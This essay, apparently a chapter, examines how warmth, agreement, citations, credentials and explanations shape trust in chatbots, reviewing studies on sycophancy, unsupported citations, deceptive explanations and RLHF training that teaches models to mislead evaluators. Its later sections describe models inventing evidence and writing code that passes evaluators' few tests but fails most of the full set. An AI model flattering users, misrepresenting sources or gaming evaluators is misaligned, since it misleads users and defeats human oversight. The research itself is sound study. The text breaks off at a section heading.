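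Agreement is more clearly connected with the truth, provided the other person judged independently. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60 per cent of the time. She consults an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with hers. The first row of the table shows the results over 1,000 questions. In the other rows, he agrees with whatever she says on half or all of the questions and judges any others for himself.

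| Automatic agreement | Agrees, she is right | Agrees, she is wrong | Disagrees, she is right | Disagrees, she is wrong | Right if he agrees | Right if he disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 480 | 80 | 120 | 320 | 86% | 27% |
| Half the time | 540 | 240 | 60 | 160 | 69% | 27% |
| Always | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 60% | – |

The independent adviser's agreement should raise her confidence from 60 to 86 per cent. Agreement from an adviser who agrees automatically half the time should raise it only to 69 per cent, and its cue validity is 0.35 rather than 0.59. This second adviser's disagreement is still as informative as the first's, because he disagrees only when he has thought about the question. Someone with a flattering adviser should therefore discount his praise but take his objections seriously. If an adviser always agrees, she learns nothing from him.

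### ChatGPT's answers to programmers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested a chatbot that was pleasant and often wrong. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52 per cent of the answers.

For another 2,000 questions, the researchers used software to compare the tone of ChatGPT's answers with that of the human answers accepted on the site. The software classed 85 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as positive, and 73 per cent of the human ones. If the two sets were mixed, a positive answer would have a 54 per cent chance of coming from ChatGPT, and any other answer a 35 per cent chance. The accepted human answers were probably right more often, so a positive tone would have been a slight sign of error across the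 mixture. The study doesn't address whether ChatGPT's more positive answers were less accurate than its other answers.

Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run the code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They still failed to recognise 39 per cent of the incorrect answers. Seven of the twelve said that thorough, readable explanations had made them think a wrong answer was right. Kabir and colleagues also mention politeness as a reason for preferring ChatGPT, but its answers were also grammatical, tidily structured and longer, so we can't tell from the study what effect politeness had alone. Most participants still preferred the human answers overall and rated them as more correct.

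The error rate of 52 per cent is out of date. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, describes steady improvement in coding but concludes that people still need to check the results. At least one weakness of GPT-3.5, its poorer performance on newer questions, persisted in later models. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT made mistakes in 47 per cent of its answers to questions that predated its release and 58 per cent of its answers to newer ones. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have also been superseded. GPT-4o's average score on Stack Overflow questions was 6.97 for those asked before its training data ended and 5.97 for those asked afterwards. The two models also graded the answers, so the scores are only a rough guide.

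Polite and blunt answers about code are thus both much more likely to be right than they were in 2023. Politeness would become a better cue only if models were less polite when they were likely to be wrong, and nobody is trying to build a chatbot that does this.

### What a greeting does

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, used a trivia game to isolate the effect of a friendly opening. Fifty participants saw questions, such as what the capital of Estonia is, along with the beginning of an AI agent's reply ("I'm certain it's...") but not its answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. Each participant played with two agents that used the same mixture of confident and hesitant phrases, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy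 to help!"

On average, the greetings made the agent seem 33 per cent warmer and 8 per cent more competent, but they increased reliance by only 1.7 per cent. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect, at 2.9 per cent, while "I'm here to help" made no clear difference. The same paper also reports that people rely 30 per cent more on models they perceive as more competent, but that figure compares participants who had different impressions of the agent and doesn't measure the effect of a greeting.

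Expressions of confidence mattered far more. In another of the experiments, participants relied on one agent 95 per cent of the time when it sounded certain and 52 per cent of the time when it sounded fairly sure. Since they couldn't see the answers, they had little to go on except the wording, so a greeting probably counted for more in this game than it would in ordinary use. But a single friendly sentence conveys much less warmth than months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers personal details.

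People who come across as warmer often seem less competent. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this with their agent, which seemed slightly more competent when it was friendlier. If that holds more generally, a company can make its chatbot warmer without making users doubt its ability.

### Models trained to be warmer

Warmth could harm users by changing what a chatbot tells them, even if they ignored its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for this effect in five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validating language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned the five models, or trained them further, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

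The researchers tested the models before and after this training on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. Error rates rose on all four, least on trivia (4.9 percentage points) and most on medical knowledge (8.6 points). The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

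To find out whether warmth was responsible, they ran several controls:

- They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and neutral. Errors rose by 3 points at most and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so further training alone doesn't explain the damage.
- The warm models gave shorter answers, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. After adjusting for length, the average increase was still 7 points.
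- On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, which suggests that the training hadn't weakened their safeguards.
- When the researchers merely instructed three of the models to be warm, without any training, errors again tended to rise, but less and not as consistently.

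These controls are good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but they don't show that it was politeness. The rewritten replies also contained validating language, and a model that has learned to validate people may go along with whatever a question suggests. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". This explanation works less well for trivia and medicine, where the questions don't usually suggest a wrong answer. GPT-4o may also have softened some facts while rewriting the replies. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 with the originals, which would catch a common problem but could easily miss a rare one.

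The results allow a rough estimate of warmth's cue validity. If the original models are wrong 20 per cent of the time and the warm ones 27.4 per cent, the correlation between warmth and accuracy is about −0.09 in an equal mixture of their answers. So a person choosing between two otherwise similar chatbots has a slight reason to trust the warmer one less. The estimate doesn't show whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are less accurate than its others.

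Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this habit from people. If human writers often sacrifice accuracy to be kind, a model that learns to write kindly may learn to do the same. If this explanation is right, the models' behavior would be indirect evidence that warmth isn't a good cue to accuracy between people either, at least when the truth is unwelcome. But the human ratings used in training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness.

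### Two routes to error

Warmth can therefore mislead users in two ways. They may be more likely to believe a wrong answer when it is friendly, and a model trained to be friendly may give more wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20 per cent of the time and users believe 60 per cent of its wrong answers. Then 12 of every 100 answers are both wrong and believed. If friendliness makes users believe 62 per cent of the wrong answers, a slightly larger effect than that of the greetings in the trivia game, the number rises to 12.4. If training for warmth instead raises the error rate to 27.4 per cent and users still believe 60 per cent of wrong answers, it rises to 16.4.

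The second route thus seems much more important, although the two studies being compared are very different. Nobody in the fine-tuning study had to decide whether to believe the warm models' answers, and a thoroughly warm model may increase trust more than a greeting does.

The two routes call for different remedies. Users can learn to ignore a friendly tone, but this won't protect them from a model that makes more mistakes. Only the developer can fix, or at least measure, the extra mistakes, but standard tests may not reveal them because the warm models did about as well on those tests as the originals.

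The third condition of the cue validity account requires that the influence work through the cue. A user who believes a warm model's wrong answer, and would have believed it in any tone, has been misinformed, but not manipulated by the warmth. Training for warmth can therefore do considerable harm that the account doesn't classify as manipulation.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Agreement can make a chatbot's answer both wrong and more convincing. For example, when someone who behaved badly asks a chatbot whether she was wrong, it may tell her that she was right, and she is more likely to believe this because it agrees with her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common it is and how it affects people.

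They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. Their material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. In one case from the study, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

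The models sided with 51 per cent of the posters who were in the wrong, so even if they had sided with every poster who was in the right, their approval would have been only about twice as common for people in the right as for people in the wrong. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong should therefore be at most 66 per cent confident that she is right after a model takes her side. The independent adviser in the earlier example would justify 80 per cent. The 66 per cent limit assumes that the forum's verdicts were correct, which is debatable, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges.

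Three experiments followed, with a total of 2,405 participants. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the forum had condemned the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read an approving reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Half of each kind of reply was written in a warm, human style and half in a neutral, machine-like one, but the style made no significant difference to these judgments. This fits the small effect of greetings in the trivia game, and suggests that taking the user's side influences people far more than sounding friendly does.

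In the second experiment, participants were told that the reply came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply worse, but its approval influenced them just as much. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends.

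Across the three experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they also rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to that source with similar questions.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. According to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. Neither version judged independently, so its approval or disapproval was no evidence of whether the user had acted well. Without a neutral group, the experiment can't show whether approval made people more sure of themselves, disapproval made them doubt themselves,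 or both. It also can't show which group ended up closer to the truth, since nobody had judged the real quarrels. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point, because forum users had already judged them.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the lack of independence. According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot always approved as when it always disapproved. In the second experiment, approval had more influence on those who thought its source was objective. Giving agreement more weight when it comes from an impartial judge is sensible, but these participants were wrong to think the chatbot was impartial.

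Agreement therefore fits the cue validity account better than politeness does. An impartial person's agreement is normally evidence that you are right. The chatbot in the live experiment would have approved of anything users said, so its approval was no evidence that they were right, but it still changed their minds. Commercial models are a less clear case. They sided with only about half of the posters whom the forum had condemned, so their approval may carry some information, though less than users assume. The second condition therefore doesn't strictly hold for these models, just as it doesn't for forecasts that are informative but greatly exaggerated.

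A user can try to make the chatbot's judgment more independent by describing the quarrel without saying which side she was on. If it still takes her side, its agreement is better evidence that she is right, because she hadn't stated a view for it to echo. But the way she tells the story may still make it obvious which side she wants the chatbot to take.

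## Signs of expertise

People judge whether a speaker knows a subject by signs such as references to published work, a professional title, or an explanation that sounds like an expert's. A chatbot can produce any of these on request, whether or not it knows the subject. References seem the hardest to fake, because a reader can look them up.

### Citations and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. The questions included how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. One group saw only the answers, and another saw the same answers with clickable links to sources. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was, and Li and Aral averaged the five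 ratings.

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But when Li and Aral reassigned participants to groups at random 500 times, only about 3 per cent of the reassignments produced a difference this large, so the effect is probably real.

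In some of the answers shown with links, Li and Aral also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 points. They conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid, but the text and the other links in these answers were still valid, so anyone who clicked on a valid link had no reason to trust the answer less. Still, participants spent the most time on the first answer, and those who got a bad link there did not trust that answer or the later ones significantly less.

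In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed some participants irrelevant citations. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five bracketed numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the addresses came from a web search on the answer. For others, the researchers picked them at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages.

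On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.7 for answers without citations, 8.1 for those with one and 8.2 for those with five. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. According to the paper's summary, trust rose even when the citations were random. But the one direct comparison it describes covers only random citations that participants had checked, and those answers scored no higher than answers without citations.

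It isn't clear why random citations did worse than valid ones. Participants could tell them apart only by moving the mouse over a number, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. The answers with random citations that they checked averaged 7.55, less than a point below those with valid ones, so noticing the mismatch could have lowered the overall average by less than a tenth of a point. Much of the 0.27-point gap may be due to chance differences between the 110 people who got valid citations and the 87 who got random ones.

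In both experiments, the researchers decided at random who would see citations, so citations were no evidence that an answer was right. People still trusted answers with citations slightly more. In Brunswik's terms, cue use was small but positive even though the cue had zero validity.

### Whether the sources support the claims

Outside such experiments, a chatbot's citations may be informative. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Nonexistent sources are no longer the main problem, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with web search still invent 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cite.

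*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether sources support the statements they are cited for. The researchers applied it to five models' answers to 1,200 medical questions, which gave over 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source. GPT-4 judged each pair and agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

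*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that the later version of the study, which covered seven models, found that between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole answers are higher because one unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported. If an answer contained five statements, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all five were supported would be only 17 per cent.

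Newer systems have similar problems. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models with web search. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 30.6 per cent misrepresented the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3 to 44.9 per cent between models. Another model evaluated the citations, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

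Seo and colleagues also asked whether each source was suitable for the question, since a personal blog may be good enough for cooking but not for medicine. They judged 27.1 per cent of the citations unsuitable. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8 per cent of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources only 12.3 per cent of the time but cited unsuitable ones 30.1 per cent of the time. A reader who recognises the name of a health agency under GPT-5's answer can therefore be fairly confident that the source is good, but much less confident that it says what the answer attributes to it.

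Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same mismatch in long research reports. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on 130 questions, and then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. Here are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Claim is supported |
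|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader can check in a few seconds whether a link works and whether the page is on the right topic, but neither check reveals much about whether the page supports the claim. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a working link was no evidence of support. The page was relevant in 93.7 per cent of cases, so even if every supported claim had a relevant page, finding one would raise the chance of support only from 47.7 to 50.9 per cent (47.7 ÷ 93.7).

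Onweller and colleagues found that reports based on more searching had less reliable citations, although such reports look more thorough. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit on search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

These figures may be somewhat too harsh. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported when the judge, another language model, gave an uncertain verdict. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although it may have been for only the last one. But a reader who sees one citation at the end of a paragraph may well make the same assumption as the researchers.

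A person usually cites a source because she got the claim from it, or at least looked there for support, but models may work differently. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes research by van Dort and Heuss on the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

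The audits don't directly measure the cue validity of citations. They check whether a source supports a claim, but the claim may be true even if the source doesn't support it. To measure cue validity, they would also have to compare claims that have citations with claims that don't. None of these audits tested human writers in the same way, so they can't show how much less reliable citations have become. Links in human writing also fail. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2014 finding that over 70 per cent of the web addresses in the Harvard Law Review no longer led to the original material.

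The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment clearly meet the second condition of the cue validity account, that the cue is unreliable here, but the citations of some commercial models do not clearly meet it. About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.5's cited claims had support. A user who assumes that nearly all of them do is trusting the citations too much, though a citation is still some evidence that a claim has support.

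### How often people check

Unlike a confident tone, a citation in an AI answer gives the reader something to check, and some people do use it that way. One of the doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said he used the search engine Perplexity precisely because it gave sources he could check. However, he described checking which sources it used, and a good source may still not support the claim.

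Most people seem to check much less. Ding and colleagues found that people checked citations for 10 per cent of answers, but they counted any movement of the mouse over a citation as a check, so the share of answers for which anyone read a source is probably lower. Only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked any. Those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. Doubt may have made them check, since finding a random citation didn't lower their trust in later answers. Li and Aral recorded about a third of a click more per page when there were links, but they counted every click on the page, so their result doesn't show how many people opened a source.

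Surveys also suggest that checking is rare, although they ask about AI output in general, not about citations in particular. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one user in three regularly checked. In the paper's own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, some said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, and 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be right.

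People may also overstate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports the results of a survey of researchers from *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in the age of AI. In the survey, 87 per cent said they always verified citations from AI, but 42 per cent admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, so some must have said both. Researchers' reputations depend on their references, so it's hard to expect someone looking up a rash to check more carefully.

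Users can't safely rely on a chatbot to check references either. *GhostCite* describes a test in which 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid. Even with web search, the models were right only 38 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, scored 56 per cent. It rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

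Whether occasional checking is enough to keep citations trustworthy depends on how many people read the same text. Hardly anyone looks up the references in a medical journal, but an author has reason to get them right because somebody might. If each reader had a 10 per cent chance of checking a particular citation, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 readers checked it. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, so the chance remains 10 per cent. Even if she finds a mistake, other users won't hear about it unless she reports or publishes it.

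A citation that nobody checks can work much like a confident tone. The reader sees that she could check it, takes this as a sign that the answer would pass, and moves on. Ding and colleagues expected the opportunity to check to increase trust, whether or not anyone took it. A company that displays links may sincerely want people to use them, but if it knows from its own records that few do, it can't use the possibility of checking to excuse unsupported claims.

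### Claims to a licence

A chatbot can borrow a profession's authority by calling itself a doctor, much as imitation institutes and journals made doubtful research look respectable. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses this. State law already barred people without a licence from using titles and letters, such as "M.D.", that imply they have one. The new law makes these rules enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or while it is running. It also prohibits wording that implies the system's advice comes from a licensed human. The boards that license the health professions enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

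This law doesn't stop a chatbot from giving medical advice or require the advice to be accurate. But a chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lopez, your cardiologist" would break the law even if its advice were excellent. In this respect the law resembles the stricter version of the cue validity account, which counts something as manipulation only if the cue is counterfeit. Software can't hold a medical licence, so the title is false no matter how often the advice is right.

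The original version of the account would need that calculation and could give the wrong result. Suppose chatbots that claimed to be doctors were more accurate than those that didn't. The claim would then be a valid cue to accuracy, and the account would not count it as manipulative. Patients would still have a good reason to object. A licence means that a particular person has trained and passed examinations, and that a board can take away her right to practise if she is negligent. A patient who believes a chatbot is such a person is mistaken about whom he can hold responsible, however good the advice.

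A disclaimer works in the opposite direction, by telling the user that the system is not a doctor. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Sonali Sharma and colleagues, found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from about 26 per cent for models from 2022 to about 1 per cent for models from 2025. Advice to see a doctor counted as a disclaimer only if the answer also stated that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

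Most users presumably know that they are talking to software, and a model that omits the disclaimers isn't claiming to be a doctor. The old disclaimers may have been no more useful for choosing between answers than ChatGPT's general warning that it can make mistakes, and people tend to stop reading a warning they see often. But the disclaimers did remind users that there was no clinician behind the clinical language. Users now almost always see that language without the reminder, and the California law doesn't require developers to restore it.

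### Explanations

Besides titles, chatbots can imitate what Simpson and Handfield call manifestations of expertise, such as good reasoning. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a plausible explanation makes people believe a false verdict. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, now a very old model.

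In a study by Danry and colleagues, about half of the verdicts on headlines were wrong, which made them nearly useless as a guide, but participants followed them anyway. A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less swayed. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were swayed slightly more by the explanation.

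Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possibility is that the difference has more to do with people's initial ratings, because those who already lean towards the right answer can move much further away from it than towards it.

The trivia results also need some caution. In an example of its materials, the preprint classes the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the figures for headlines, which came from different participants.

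Danry and colleagues' participants were less persuaded by explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. For instance, one headline claimed that the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 wrote that this was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if it had, that wouldn't support the headline. The participants were more discerning than the people in Ellen Langer's photocopier queue, where even an empty "because" worked.

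Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. The preprint is unclear about the direction of this effect, but the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), confirms that people found invalid explanations less credible. The study used roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations, so if the average explanation added 0.32 points, valid ones added about 0.5 and invalid ones about 0.15. This gives some support to Simpson and Handfield, who think that novices can often tell when a story doesn't make sense, although a liar can invent a story that makes sense.

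The result also complicates the case for calling explanations counterfeit cues. Someone who accepts a valid argument with a false premise is mistaken only about the premise, like anyone who believes a lie. The cue validity account better fits the smaller effect of invalid explanations, which did not support the verdict and could persuade people only by looking like reasons. That effect, 0.15 points, is a rough estimate and may not differ from zero. Most of the harm in this experiment seems to have come from the false verdicts and from false but relevant claims, which readers need knowledge of the subject to catch.

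## Systems trained for approval or persuasion

Danry and colleagues had an AI system argue for false verdicts. A model can also learn to make wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it, if its developers train it on the judgments of people who can't easily check its answers.

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The developers want correct answers, but the training rewards high scores, which at best reflect what raters approve of.

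### How training detaches a cue

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and half are right. A cue, such as a tidy list of supporting facts, appears in 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The raters have no time to check the answers, so they approve those with the cue and reject the rest. The table shows what happens if training adds the cue to half of the answers that lacked it, and then to all of them, without making any answer more accurate.

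| | Cue, right | Cue, wrong | No cue, right | No cue, wrong | Right if cue | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% | 40% |
| Partway | 450 | 350 | 50 | 150 | 56% | 70% |
| After training | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Before training, the raters' rule is a good one. It gives the correct verdict on 700 of the 1,000 answers, and the cue's validity is 0.41. Partway through training, the validity has fallen to 0.25. By the end, every answer has the cue, so its validity, which is a correlation, is undefined, and the cue no longer helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Approval has risen from 60 to 100 per cent, so anyone who judged the model by its ratings would think it had greatly improved.

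The model could also win approval by being right more often, but adding the cue is more effective. Turning a wrong answer into a typical right one raises its chance of approval from 40 to 80 per cent, while adding the cue raises it to 100 per cent and is probably easier to learn. Once every answer has the cue, being right wins the model no further approval. Some checking would help. If raters thoroughly checked a random tenth of the answers and went by the cue for the others, correcting a wrong answer that had the cue would raise its chance of approval from 90 to 100 per cent, but adding the cue to a wrong answer would still raise it from 0 to 90 per cent.

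Nobody in this example intends to mislead, just as Nguyen's junk food company doesn't intend to exploit a weakness for sugar. The model's accuracy also stays the same, whereas the models trained for warmth made more mistakes.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences of the people whose ratings they learn from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the rating data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers designed to reveal a bias towards superficial features, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of cases. A chatbot may therefore learn to use a cue more than its raters wanted.

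### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters rely on a cue instead of checking. They first had some crowd workers look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most AI-generated and the rest written by people, while others scored the same texts for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although most people would presumably say they care about accuracy.

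In a second experiment, they instructed five models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

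| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain an error, but crowd workers were less than a third as likely to report an error in them. In an equal mixture of the two kinds, the correlation between an authoritative tone and accuracy would be about −0.16, so the crowd workers relied on a cue that, in this sample, was associated with lower accuracy.

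The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowd workers' because they come from only about 60 answers of each kind, and the people checking had a hypothesis to test. The instructions also affected length as well as tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why they contained fewer errors, but it makes it more surprising that crowd workers reported more errors in them.

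Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. This correlation alone could cause training on ratings to make a model sound more sure of itself. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

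A later study, *Style Over Substance* (2025), likewise found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. It proposes scoring accuracy separately from other qualities, which made AI judges more accurate but made no significant difference to crowd workers. That fits the earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues that people missed most factual errors even when asked about them directly.

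### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models and then tested whether people were worse at judging them, which neither of these earlier studies did. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, each of which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

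They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reasonably imitated human raters, who had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

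Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

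| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. With the model trained on task ratings, people made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

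The effect of training was clearest in the programming task. The students' method of running a few simple tests was sensible, since a program that passes them usually has a fair chance of working. After training, some programs passed all three to five of a student's tests but failed most of the full set. They were also harder to read, which pushed the students to rely on tests even more. The students made no less effort, spending slightly longer on these programs and trying slightly more tests. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. One person accepted a wrong answer because of statistics it had made up.

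As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training in general, was responsible for the larger rise in the first models.

### The dispute over the reading task

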